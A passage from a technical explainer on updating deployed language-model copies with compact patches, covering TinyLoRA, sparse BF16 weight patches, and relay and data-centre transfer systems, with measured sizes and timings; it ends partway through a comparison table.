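Even at rank 1, a LoRA adapter for a model of this size has millions of numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this with a method they call TinyLoRA:

1. For each matrix W, a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds the directions in which W acts most strongly. Morris and colleagues keep the two strongest. The matrix V holds the input patterns for these directions, U holds the output patterns, and Σ holds their strengths.
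2. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, fixes these three matrices and trains only a small matrix R that recombines the directions: W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ. With two directions, R has four numbers.
3. TinyLoRA builds R from fixed random matrices P₁, P₂ and so on, and trains only how much of each to use: R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ. If there is only one random matrix, training has a single number, v₁, to adjust.
4. Several matrices in the model share the same trained numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model in the experiments, has 196 matrices to adapt. With 13 trained numbers, each one controls about 15 matrices.

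Morris and colleagues trained a patch of 13 numbers, which takes up 26 bytes at 16 bits per number. They used reinforcement learning on the GSM8K math problems. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and a program rewarded those with the right final answer. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, and to 95% with a patch of 120 numbers. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million numbers.

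However, the starting point of 76% is uncertain. The paper's text gives this figure, but a table for a separate experiment, which trained the models on harder problems, lists the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before training. In that table, 76.0% is the score of a smaller model with 3 billion weights. If 88.2% is correct, the 13 numbers added about 3 percentage points, not 15.

The harder tests leave more room for improvement. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K, the untrained model scored 40.3%. Training 13 numbers raised this to 50.1%, training 196 numbers raised it to 53.2%, and training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier project, so differences in testing may account for part of the gain.

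### Why reinforcement learning may need less space

Morris and colleagues explain the difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning by the information each provides. A written solution contains many tokens, and supervised training pushes the model to reproduce all of them, including the author's wording, without distinguishing the details that matter for getting the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, and the only new information is whether each answer was right, which is at most one bit. Training consistently rewards features that lead to right answers, while the effects of irrelevant details tend to cancel out over many attempts.

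This makes a small patch plausible, but it doesn't predict that 13 numbers would be enough. With 7,500 problems, four solutions each and three passes through the data, the rewards could provide up to 90,000 bits, while 13 numbers can store only 208 bits. The model must therefore have already had most of what it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that it knew enough mathematics and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

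The comparison also changes two things at once, since the supervised model imitated text that someone else had written. Imitation can work with a fairly small patch when a model imitates a closely related one. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained rank-32 adapters to match the predictions of models already trained with reinforcement learning. With only 100 problems, the adapters matched those models' accuracy in all four pairs of models. The adapters had 0.27% to 0.49% as many weights as the base model, which would be about 40 to 70 MB for a 7-billion-weight model.

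Tan and colleagues tested the information argument more directly by training the same adapter with supervised training and with reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy on three-digit addition, the supervised version had stored about three times as much information about its training examples. They also hid two-digit secrets in the training data. Supervised training stored 92% of this information. Reinforcement learning stored none because the model hardly ever guessed a secret and so received no reward for it.

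If the model never produces the replacement for the outdated equipment instruction by chance, reinforcement learning can't reward it, however large the patch is. The developer would have to supply the text through supervised training or in the input. TinyLoRA's results apply most directly to corrections that make a model use an ability it already has.

### What the 26 bytes leave out

To apply the 13 numbers, a copy must already have the exact base model, know which matrices share which number, and have the same U, Σ, V and random matrices as the trainer. The copy can generate the random matrices from an agreed starting number and calculate U, Σ and V from its own weights. But the calculation doesn't have a unique result, so different software may reverse the signs of some directions and produce a different change. If the developer sends U, Σ and V to avoid this, the first delivery is about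 as large as a rank-2 LoRA adapter, though later patches can reuse those matrices.

At 26 bytes, a patch of 13 numbers is a minor part of the delivery. A common checksum, SHA-256, is larger, at 32 bytes. Reducing a patch from 5 MB to 26 bytes saves only two seconds on a 20 Mbit/s link, but the saving matters more to someone who stores a separate patch for each of millions of users. Small patches are also useful in theoretical work. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA because mathematical guarantees about a trained model's performance on new problems require extreme compression of the change to the model.

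Even a 26-byte patch can affect behaviour widely, because almost every weight in all 196 matrices may be slightly different once a copy has calculated W′.

### When a patch is too small to learn

The results with 13 numbers may not carry over to other models. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems during its original training. Training fewer than five numbers barely improved the Llama models. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers than smaller ones. All the experiments were in mathematics.

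In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared more than 12 methods on a model with 1.5 billion weights. (RLVR is reinforcement learning in which a program can check the answers.) They came to a less favourable conclusion, that a patch needs a minimum capacity to learn complex reasoning. The scores below are averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

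| What the training could change | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 40.5% |
| IA³: numbers that scale signals inside the model | 22.3% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5% |
| VeRA: scaling numbers for fixed random matrices | 40.7% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5% |
| All weights | 44.9% |
| DoRA: LoRA with a separate adjustment of size | 46.6% |

The rank-1 adapter had far more than 13 numbers, yet it brought no improvement. But the experiment differs from Morris and colleagues' in ways that could explain the lack of improvement. The model was much smaller, and it had already learned to reason from a stronger model, so even training all its weights added only 4.4 points. Yin and colleagues also used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for all the methods in their main comparison. Morris and colleagues tried seven rates and chose the best for each patch size, because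 small patches often need a different rate from large ones.

Lack of capacity can't fully explain the worst results either. IA³ starts with settings that leave the model unchanged, so a patch that was merely too small to learn should have stayed near the unchanged model's 40.5%. Instead it fell to 22.3%, which means training damaged the model. PiSSA, a version of LoRA with the same rank as the standard adapter, fell to 0.2%. Yin and colleagues blame its use of the strongest directions in each matrix, which they say conflicts with how reinforcement learning changes a model. That explanation can't be complete, because TinyLoRA also uses the strongest directions and worked on Qwen2.5.

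The two papers support testing several patch sizes on the actual model and correction. Starting with a patch of only 13 numbers makes little sense, because an adapter of 5 to 80 MB is already quick to send and has more capacity to learn the correction.

### Changed weights

If no adapter learns the correction well enough, the developer can train all the weights and send the ones that changed. Each copy overwrites the old values with the new ones, so the model runs as fast as before and needs no special software while it runs. To remove the patch, the copy needs the old values, either from its own storage or from the developer.

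The size then depends on how many of the stored values differ, which was only about 1% per step in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs. It also depends on the form of the file. If a developer merges a 5 MB adapter into the weights and then lists every value that changed, the list can be many times larger than the adapter, even though both produce the same model.

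## Why successive checkpoints differ in so few weights

In reinforcement learning, about 99% of the BF16 values stay the same between neighbouring checkpoints. Each training step adjusts almost every weight, but most adjustments are too small to change the weight's value once it is rounded to BF16. The developer can therefore send a *sparse patch*, which lists only the weights that changed and their new values.

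### How rounding hides an update

At each step, the trainer calculates a gradient for every weight. The gradient gives the direction in which to move the weight and how sensitive the result is to it. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the gradients were not zero. An optimiser then turns the gradients into changes. The usual one, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Apart from small correction terms, it calculates

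new weight = old weight − learning rate × average gradient ÷ √(average squared gradient)

If the gradient stays at the same value, the division gives 1 or −1, so the weight moves by the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. If the gradient keeps changing sign, its average is close to zero and the weight hardly moves. A typical learning rate for reinforcement learning on language models is 0.000003, so a weight usually moves by about that much or less in one step. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that with Adam's default settings, a weight cannot move by more than ten times the learning rate in one step. With the settings common in recent large models, the limit is 1.4 times the learning rate.

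BF16 has 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the numbers. A weight's BF16 value changes only when the weight passes the halfway point to a neighbouring value. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that a weight w must change by roughly |w|/256 for this to happen. A weight of 0.02 therefore needs a change of about 0.000078, 26 times the update of 0.000003.

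The trainer keeps its master weights in FP32, which preserves the small updates. Suppose a weight starts at 0.02 and every step increases it by 0.000003.

| Training step | Trainer's FP32 weight | BF16 value in the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020000 | 0.020020 |
| 1 | 0.020003 | 0.020020 |
| 26 | 0.020078 | 0.020020 |
| 27 | 0.020081 | 0.020142 |

The copies start with 0.020020 because that is the BF16 value nearest to 0.02. The halfway point to the next value up is just under 0.020081, so the copies don't change until step 27, when all 27 updates take effect together. If the updates lowered the weight instead, the copies would change at step 14, because 0.02 is closer to the lower halfway point.

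In a model with billions of weights, some are always about to cross a rounding boundary and change their BF16 value. Neighbouring BF16 values near 0.02 are about 41 updates apart, so if all weights were this size and moved steadily in one direction, one in 41, or about 2.5%, would change at each step. The measured share is lower, presumably because many weights move back and forth. Very small weights are an exception, since a single update can change the BF16 value of a weight below about 0.0008, but only 2% to 5% of the weights were that small in the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined.

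### How many weights change in practice

Those five models came from three families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3) and had between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. Miahi and Belilovsky trained each for 400 steps on competition mathematics, with four repetitions that differed only in their random choices. On average, about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same from one step to the next, and the share never fell below about 98%. It was lowest around step 20, when the learning rate had just risen from zero to its full value. The rounding explanation predicts this timing, since larger updates cross more halfway points. The share recovered over the next 20 to 30 steps as Adam's averages settled.

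It is unclear whether these runs kept FP32 master weights. An appendix describes them as pure BF16 training, in which the trainer has no FP32 weights and hidden updates are lost. If so, the runs don't test the gradual accumulation shown in the table. But Miahi and Belilovsky also trained a model with 1.5 billion weights in the standard way, with FP32 master weights, and more than 99.4% of its BF16 values stayed the same at each step.

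Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared the formats directly in a single run of Qwen3-30B, a model with about 30 billion weights.

| Format | Weights that changed in one update |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 2.43% |
| BF16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

The training was the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from rounding. FP16 has finer steps than BF16, so it rounds away fewer updates. A developer who chooses FP16 for its precision would therefore have to send about four times as many values. Hu and colleagues also tested five kinds of reinforcement learning on this model, and the BF16 figure stayed between 0.60% and 0.70%. In four models with 8 to 671 billion weights, at least 98% of the BF16 values stayed the same.

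Other models change more. *RL over Commodity Networks* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes SparrowRL, a training system that sends sparse patches between distant data centres. One training step changed 1.12% of the weights in Qwen3-4B, 1.85% in Qwen2.5-72B, 1.99% in GLM4-9B and 2.56% in Llama3-8B. Three training algorithms tested on Qwen3-8B changed between 0.93% and 1.06% of its weights. The choice of model seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm, so a developer who plans for 1% may need a patch two and a half times as large.

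Leaving unchanged matrices out of a patch would save very little, because the changed weights are scattered through the model. In Hu and colleagues' runs, only 5% to 6% of the matrices had no changes. Even in Qwen3-30B, where sub-networks called experts each process only some of the tokens, 98% of the expert matrices changed in every one of ten consecutive updates.

The same weights tend to change repeatedly. By the tenth update, more than 70% of the changed positions in a typical matrix had already changed in an earlier one. This helps explain why Miahi and Belilovsky also found that less than 2% of the values differed after eight steps. If every step changed a different 1% of the weights, about 8% would differ.

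### From changed weights to a patch file

PULSESync, the system that Miahi and Belilovsky built, produces a sparse patch as follows:

1. It compares the new BF16 weights with the previous ones, bit by bit.
2. It lists the position of every weight that differs, in order, together with the new value.
3. It replaces each position with the distance from the one before. For example, positions 1,000,000, 1,000,120 and 1,000,305 become 1,000,000, 120 and 185.
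4. It stores these smaller numbers in one or two bytes each instead of four.
5. It runs a general-purpose compression program over the result.

The receiving copy reverses the last three steps and writes the new values over the old ones.

Positions take up much of a patch file, because a plain position needs 4 bytes and a BF16 value needs only 2. For a model with 7 billion weights, a 1% change therefore takes 70 million × 6 bytes = 420 MB, or 3% of the 14 GB model. Hu and colleagues shorten most positions to 2 bytes and compress the values to as little as 60% of their size, which brings the total to about 3.2 bytes per changed weight, or 224 MB. Miahi and Belilovsky tested their encoding on 270 patches, which were on average 79 times smaller than the complete model. At that ratio, the patch here would be about 177 MB. Most of the compression came from the general-purpose program, and shortening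 the positions improved it by a further 23%.

*AREAL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 2% of the weights changed between versions of Qwen3-30B, yet the compressed patches were only about 16 times smaller than the compressed complete model (2.5 to 2.9 GB compared with 44.5 GB). The patches were this large because they also had to store the positions of the changed weights.

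#### New values instead of differences

Sending the amount by which each weight changed, instead of its new value, can introduce errors because computers round the results of additions and subtractions. Suppose a format keeps three significant digits and a weight goes from 1.00 to 0.0123. The difference is 0.9877, which rounds to 0.988. The copy then calculates 1.00 − 0.988 = 0.012, not the trainer's 0.0123. The copy applies the next patch to this wrong value, so errors can add up over a long series of patches.

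Sending the trainer's raw updates would work even worse. A copy that stores 0.020020 in BF16 and adds 0.000003 gets 0.020020 again after rounding. After 27 such updates, the copy would still store 0.020020, while the trainer's rounded weight would have changed to 0.020142.

PULSESync avoids this by sending each changed weight's new value instead of the difference. The copy does no arithmetic, so every listed weight is exactly right after the patch, and the others were already right. A copy that started from the correct base version is therefore still exact after a thousand patches. Peng and colleagues also point out that applying the same patch twice does no harm, whereas adding a difference twice would produce the wrong weight.

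#### The result in live training

In live runs over the public internet, the average patch was 108 MB, about 130 times smaller than the 14 GB template. Miahi and Belilovsky did three runs on mathematics and three on programming, and the reduction was more than a hundredfold in all six. Each patch covered up to eight training steps. At 3.2 bytes per changed weight, 108 MB is about 34 million weights, or half a percent of the model.

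The saving was larger than the 79-fold saving in the encoding test, probably because the live runs used a learning rate of 0.000001, a third of the rate in the test. The models' accuracy still rose by about 50 percentage points on both tasks. Some of this gain may reflect learning the required answer format, which also counted towards the reward.

#### Finding the changes without keeping an old copy

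The comparison in step 1 needs the previous weights, but Adam overwrites them, so PULSESync keeps a copy in the trainer's main memory. The copy takes 14 GB for the model in the running example, but about 1.3 TB for one with 671 billion weights.

Hu and colleagues keep the second set only briefly. Their system copies the BF16 weights just before they change, compares the copy with the updated weights, records which positions changed and deletes the copy. If several steps pass before the next patch, the list of positions keeps growing. It may include the position of a weight that changed and then changed back, which makes the patch slightly larger but still correct.

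Peng and colleagues recompute the old weights instead of storing a second set. After a step, the trainer still has the new weight, the learning rate and both of Adam's averages, so it can solve Adam's formula for the old weight. It does this for a small group of weights at a time. For Qwen3-30B, within one data centre, this reduced peak main memory use by at least 87% and peak GPU memory use by about 41%, compared with the lowest use among the other systems they tested.

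Rounding makes the recovered weight slightly inexact, and Peng and colleagues don't promise an exact match. If the recovered weight falls on the wrong side of a halfway point, the patch could leave out a weight that really changed, so a checksum is particularly useful with this method. The formula also undoes only one step, because going back further takes gradients that the trainer has normally discarded. A developer who updates a product once a week needs neither method, because the old template is still in storage.

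### When most weights change

Patches are sparse only when updates are small compared with the gaps between stored values. At a learning rate of 0.00003, ten times the example's, the weight of 0.02 would reach its next BF16 value after three steps instead of 27. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more weights changed as they raised the learning rate, but training became unstable above about 0.000005. The need for stable training therefore tends to keep learning rates in reinforcement learning low enough for patches to be small.

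Supervised fine-tuning often uses higher learning rates and changes most of the weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after supervised fine-tuning and found that only 6% to 15% of the weights had stayed the same. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that 0.6% to 18.8% had stayed the same in three other models. A sparse patch takes 3.2 bytes per changed weight, so it is as large as the template once about 62% of the weights have changed, and in these cases the developer might as well send the template.

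The training text also seems to matter. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 91% of a model's weights stayed the same after supervised training on answers it had produced itself. Only about 7% stayed the same when models trained on preferences between answers unlike their own, even though the group counts this method as reinforcement learning. They argue that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text it was already likely to write. The models and training settings also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the text from that of the learning rate.

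The developer would probably have to correct the outdated equipment instruction by supervised training on outside text. A sparse patch might then save nothing, but an adapter would still be small.

Sparse patches don't help copies that run in FP32, since almost every FP32 weight changes at every step. Few copies of large language models run in that format.

### One step compared with a whole training run

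The 99% figure describes neighbouring checkpoints, but a developer with copies on customers' machines or robots would more likely send one patch after a whole training run. Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that it had changed roughly 5% to 30% of the weights.

Even this range understates how many weights an exact patch must include. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights around 0.001, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.0000076 apart, so a weight's stored value could change and the weight would still count as unchanged. With a much stricter limit, the share of changed weights rose from 4% to 28% in one model and from 19% to 48% in another. Across the twelve models they recounted, the share ranged from 12% to 50%.

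Zhu and colleagues counted a weight as changed if its BF16 value differed at all. In twelve models trained with reinforcement learning, between 8% and 64% of the weights had changed. The highest figures came from a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained for more than 3,000 steps on several subjects.

Suppose a run changes 20% of the weights in the 7-billion-weight model. The patch then has to carry 1.4 billion values:

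1.4 billion × 3.2 bytes ≈ 4.5 GB

This is about a third of the 14 GB template, so the saving has fallen from 130-fold to about threefold. The exact figure depends on the encoding. With this many changes, a map with one bit for each weight in the model would need 0.9 GB, compared with 2.8 GB for a list of positions, and would reduce the patch to about 2.6 GB. But the developer can also compress the template. The 44.5 GB that Peng and colleagues report for Qwen3-30B is about a quarter less than the model's uncompressed size, and the same reduction would shrink the 14 GB template to a little over 10 GB.

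The developer also can't turn these changes into a small LoRA adapter without losing some of them. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes in four models had an average rank of more than 99% of the maximum. A small adapter can't reproduce the same weights, though it may still be able to learn the same behaviour.

If a copy only needs the final version, it is better to compare the first and last versions and send a single patch than to send a long series of small ones. After 130 patches of 108 MB each, the copy has downloaded as much data as a complete template. A series also sends many weights more than once. In one run, Mukherjee and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints, and neighbouring ones differed in 7% of the weights on average. The 20 differences add up to 140% of the model, but the whole run changed only 23% of the weights.

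Rounding alone doesn't explain why so many weights stay the same over a long training run. The trainer keeps small updates in FP32, so steady movement in one direction would eventually add up to a visible change. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that most weights had received no updates at all. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Miahi and Belilovsky's finding that 99% of gradients are not zero. It also conflicts with a test by Zhu and colleagues, in which a higher learning rate changed most of the weights that had previously stayed the same.

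Zhu and colleagues argue instead that the original model determines where visible changes occur. They compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and training methods. In the layer they examined, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. When they rearranged some of the original weights without changing the model's outputs, the overlap disappeared in the rearranged parts.

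The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. In checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that accuracy went up and down as the changes accumulated.

### Choosing in advance which weights may change

Earlier researchers had to force patches to be small. *Deep Partial Updating* (Qu, Liu and Thiele, 2020) dealt with small devices that run a neural network while a server retrains it on new data. The connections were too slow to send the whole network each time. The method estimates which weights contribute most to the improvement and updates only that small subset in each round.

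This lets the developer choose the patch size, whatever the learning rate or the length of the run. But the devices receive a different model from the one full retraining would have produced, and that model's accuracy depends on which weights were selected. PULSESync leaves out only the weights whose stored values are already correct, so the copies get exactly the model the developer trained.

Later experiments suggest that training only well-chosen weights can work for language models too. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model normally, noted which weights had changed, then started again and let only those weights change. The second model scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the first. No weight differed between the two models by more than 0.0001. However, they had to complete a full training run to find out which weights to select.

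Zhu and colleagues tried choosing beforehand which weights reinforcement learning could change. Of the selections they tested, the worst was the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions, although this selection had worked for supervised fine-tuning. Training stayed close to a normal run when they instead chose small weights and weights outside those directions.

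## Carrying a patch or a full model to every copy

A finished patch or template has to reach every copy and replace the copy's current weights. Over slow links, the time this takes depends mainly on file size. Over the fastest links inside a data centre, most of the time goes into other work, such as rearranging the weights and getting all the machines to pause together.

### From upload to resumed service

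Both kinds of update go through the same seven steps, and the copy can keep working during most of them.

| Step | Full model | Patch | Can the copy keep working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | The developer sends the whole file | The developer finds and encodes the changes, then sends them | Yes |
| Spread | Relays or storage servers pass the file on | The same | Yes |
| Download | The copy receives the file | The same | Yes, if it has room to store the file |
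| Decode | The copy arranges the weights as its software needs them | The copy decompresses the patch and works out where each value belongs | Yes, if it has spare memory |
| Pause | The copy stops calculating | The same | No |
| Swap | The copy switches to the new weights | The copy overwrites the changed values | No |
| Resume | The copy accepts requests again | The same | Yes |

Decoding often includes translating the positions of weights, because training software and serving software arrange the same weights differently. For example, three separate matrices in the trainer may form one large matrix in the copy, so a weight's position in the trainer's file may not match its position in the copy's memory. A large model also runs on several GPUs that each hold only part of the weights. Peng and colleagues map one arrangement to the other before the updates begin, then translate only the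 positions of the changed weights.

The copy has to stop calculating during the swap, or it would run some layers with old weights and others with new ones. Many systems let it finish its current answers first. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes servers that can also change weights partway through an answer. This is useful in training because the later words come from a more recent version, but a customer using a product would get one answer written by two versions of the model.

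Full redeployment takes much longer if the copy has to restart its software. NVIDIA's *ModelExpress*, a company account of a tool for distributing models, reports that starting a new copy of the large model DeepSeek-V4 Pro took eight minutes. Fetching the weights and some prepared program code from a running copy cut this to 1 minute 44 seconds. The transfer took less than ten seconds, so most of the remaining time went into starting and preparing the software. Replacing the weights inside a running program avoids that work, whether the new weights come from a patch or a template.

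### Direct sending, relays and shared storage

Suppose the developer in the running example has a 10 Gbit/s uplink and sends a separate file to each of the 10,000 copies:

template: 10,000 × 14 GB × 8 ÷ 10 Gbit/s = 112,000 seconds, or about 31 hours

patch: 10,000 × 108 MB × 8 ÷ 10 Gbit/s = 864 seconds, or about 14 minutes

If the developer serves all the copies at once, each gets only 1 Mbit/s, however fast its own connection is.

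Relays remove this bottleneck. The developer could send the file to 100 relays, each with its own 10 Gbit/s link and 100 copies to serve. This takes about 19 minutes, and the relays need another 19 to send the file to the copies. If they forward each piece as soon as it arrives, the two stages overlap and the whole delivery takes little more than 19 minutes.

The copies can also act as relays. In NVIDIA's tool, each copy that has loaded the model becomes a source for later copies. If every source serves one new copy at a time, the number of sources doubles each round, so 14 rounds are enough for 10,000 copies.

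| Route, with 10 Gbit/s for every sender | Template | Patch | Download speed each copy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to every copy | 31 hours | 14 minutes | 1 Mbit/s |
| 100 relays that wait for the whole file | 37 minutes | 17 seconds | 100 Mbit/s |
| 100 relays that forward pieces at once | 19 minutes | 9 seconds | 100 Mbit/s |
| Copies that pass the file on, doubling each round | 2.6 minutes | 1.2 seconds | 10 Gbit/s |

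The patch arrives 130 times faster than the full model on every route, but relays reduce the time it saves from 31 hours to 19 minutes or less. Saving 19 minutes hardly matters to a developer who updates once a month. Relays can't speed up a copy's own connection, though. On a 20 Mbit/s link, the full model still takes 93 minutes and the patch 43 seconds.

Machines can also form a chain, in which each one forwards pieces to the next while still receiving others. *BLITZSCALE* (2024) uses this method to start extra copies when demand rises, and notes that the loading time hardly depends on the number of receivers. But one slow machine in a simple chain delays every machine behind it.

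Relays also help inside data centres. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes clusters where groups of machines have fast internal links but share a limited number of connections to other groups. Sending the weights directly from the trainer to every machine would overload those connections, so the paper's design sends them to a few machines in each group, which pass them on to the others.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) sent complete models over the public internet, through a tree of relays, to scattered servers, some with consumer GPUs. The servers kept working with older weights while the new ones arrived, so the transfers didn't interrupt them. Ruan and colleagues object that systems of this kind train on answers from versions several steps old, which they say makes the trained model worse.

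With shared storage, the developer uploads the file once and each copy downloads it when ready. The upload takes 11 seconds for the template and about a tenth of a second for the patch. The storage provider then delivers 140 TB for the template or about 1.1 TB for the patch, and may charge for the transfer. At an assumed $0.05 per GB, each update would cost $7,000 with the template or $54 with the patch. A cluster can reduce the charge by downloading the file once and sharing it internally.

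With shared storage, the developer doesn't need to know which copies are online, and a copy that crashes doesn't delay the others. But shared storage adds steps that direct transfers avoid. Peng and colleagues tested patches through shared storage at 0.1 to 10 Gbit/s and delivered them up to 19.9 times faster than complete checkpoints. Their method was also up to 3.2 times faster than PULSESync, which sends sparse patches too, so much of that difference must come from how the patches are built and applied.

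### SparrowRL: patches between distant data centres

In reinforcement learning, a transfer adds no delay if it finishes while the servers are still producing answers with the old weights. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, a model with 8 billion weights spends about 45 seconds producing answers in each step. Sending the full 16 GB model takes 1.3 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and 128 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. To finish within the 45 seconds, the full model would need about 2.8 Gbit/s, while a 202 MB patch would need only 36 Mbit/s.

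Their system, SparrowRL, delivers a patch as follows:

1. The trainer scans the weights for changes and sends each part of the patch as soon as it is ready.
2. It spreads the parts over several connections. If one connection loses data and has to resend it, the others carry on.
3. One server in each region receives the patch and forwards the parts to its neighbours as they arrive.
4. Each server stores the patch while it continues working with the old weights.
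5. When the trainer gives the order, the server finishes its current batch of answers, writes the new values into its memory and starts using the new version.

Ruan and colleagues tested this between a trainer in the United States and servers in Canada, over a link that varied between 500 Mbit/s and 1 Gbit/s. Sending the complete 8-billion-weight model took around 200 seconds per step, longer than the 128 seconds calculated for a steady 1 Gbit/s. Sending the patch took 4.7 seconds over one connection and 2.9 seconds over several. Finding the changes took about another 5 seconds but overlapped with other work. Five training steps took 5 minutes 9 seconds with patches and 15 minutes 48 seconds with complete models.

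Across three model sizes and three sets of mathematics problems, SparrowRL processed 2.4 to 9.5 times as much text per second as the system that sent complete models. Part of this gain came from using several connections, and when the complete models were sent that way too, the advantage fell to between 1.5 and 6 times. SparrowRL's speed was within 9% of an estimate for the same work inside one data centre with very fast links. Each experiment lasted only seven training steps, which is enough to measure delivery times but not to show how the system handles failures over weeks.

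Patches helped more over longer distances. With servers in Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland, sending complete models cut the total speed to about a sixth of what it was with servers in Canada alone, because every step had to wait for the slowest transfer. SparrowRL slowed by 14%. The regional relays made a smaller difference, raising the overall speed by 4% on one set of problems and 14% on the other in a separate test between Canada and Australia.

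Slower links are also cheaper to rent. Ruan and colleagues estimate that their system processed 1.21 to 1.59 times as much text per dollar as reserved machines with fast links. The estimate leaves out charges for sending data between providers, which they consider negligible.

### Patches in commercial and open-source systems

Cursor used shared storage to train Composer 2, a coding model with about a trillion weights. After every training step, each trainer machine compared its part of the weights with its previous upload and sent only the differences. Many machines shared the uploading and downloading, which ran in the background so that the trainer never waited. Clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded the differences and rebuilt the new version without a direct connection to the trainer.

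Fireworks AI, which ran the servers for Cursor, describes a similar system in which the average patch is 20.3 GiB, or 2% of the full 1,024 GiB model (1 GiB is about 1.07 GB). Over 50 steps, the system sent 94% less data than it would have by sending the full model at every step. The reduction was less than 98% because the system also sends complete models occasionally, and two of them in 50 steps would account for the difference.

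Hugging Face built an open-source version for its training library TRL. In a sample log, one update takes 9.4 seconds, but the server pauses for only 1.1 seconds because the upload happens while the server is still working. The server downloads the patch during the pause, which is fine for a 27 MB file on a fast connection. A 108 MB patch on a 20 Mbit/s link would pause the copy for at least 43 seconds. The copy could avoid this by downloading the patch before pausing.

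Baseten's *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts*, an account by a company that rents out model servers, moves as much work as possible out of the pause. The trainer compares the old and new weights bit by bit, with an operation called XOR that gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. Since hardly any weights change, the result is almost all zeros and compresses extremely well. The servers then do the following:

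1. They decompress the patch with a program that skips the long runs of zeros, which takes 17 seconds.
2. They combine the differences with the old weights to get the new values, and work out where these belong in GPU memory. This takes another 5 to 10 seconds.
3. They pause for 6 seconds to write the new values.
4. They resume service and update their stored copy of the complete model in the background, ready for the next patch.

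Step 2 makes it safe to repeat a failed write because the servers write new values, not differences from the old ones. The pause was 12 seconds until Baseten combined tens of thousands of small writes into a few large ones.

The companies measured their own systems, and three of the four sell services that depend on them.

| System | Full model | Patch | Time for one update | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
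| Cursor | About 1 trillion weights | "A handful of gigabytes" | Not given | Not given |
| Fireworks AI | 1,024 GiB | 20.3 GiB | A few minutes | Well under a minute |
| Hugging Face | 1.2 GB | 20 to 35 MB | 9.4 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Baseten | 717 GiB | 1.55 GiB | 36 seconds on average | 6 seconds |

The sizes are hard to compare because Baseten's figure comes from a test patch in which only 0.09% of the weights had changed, while the patches in Fireworks AI's example were much larger relative to the model. A developer planning a network shouldn't assume the smallest ratio in the table.

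Baseten's times also show that an even smaller patch would save little time. Decompressing, preparing and writing the values take roughly 28 to 33 of the 36 seconds. At 10 Gbit/s, sending the 1.55 GiB would take only 1.3 seconds.

### Sending the whole model inside a data centre

The usual way to send a full model inside a data centre is a broadcast. The trainer gathers the weights on one machine, or a few, and sends everything to every GPU that runs the model. This is wasteful because each GPU keeps only its own part of the model and discards the rest. It also leaves most of the trainer's network connections idle.

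In newer systems, each trainer GPU sends the weights it holds directly to the GPUs that need them, using RDMA, a technique that lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through that machine's processor. These connections typically carry 400 Gbit/s per GPU, so a single connection could carry the 14 GB template in 0.28 seconds.

Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *fabric-lib*, describe such a system at the AI search company Perplexity. It sent Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, from 256 training GPUs to 128 serving GPUs in about 1.2 seconds. Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) reports sending a 1.6 TB model in 3.9 seconds, compared with 86 seconds by broadcast. Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, measured 7.5 seconds for Kimi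 K2 using the software library vLLM's own version. That update delivered 7.9 TB in total, which would take about 105 minutes over the running example's 10 Gbit/s uplink.

A well-organised broadcast can also be fast. Moonshot AI's *Checkpoint Engine* takes about 20 seconds to update the company's Kimi K2 model across thousands of GPUs. In the tool's published tests, an update took 14.4 seconds with 16 GPUs and 16.0 seconds with 256.

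These times cover different parts of the process, so the table below is not a ranking.

| System | Model | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licker and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 1.2 seconds | Preparing and sending, measured on one training GPU |
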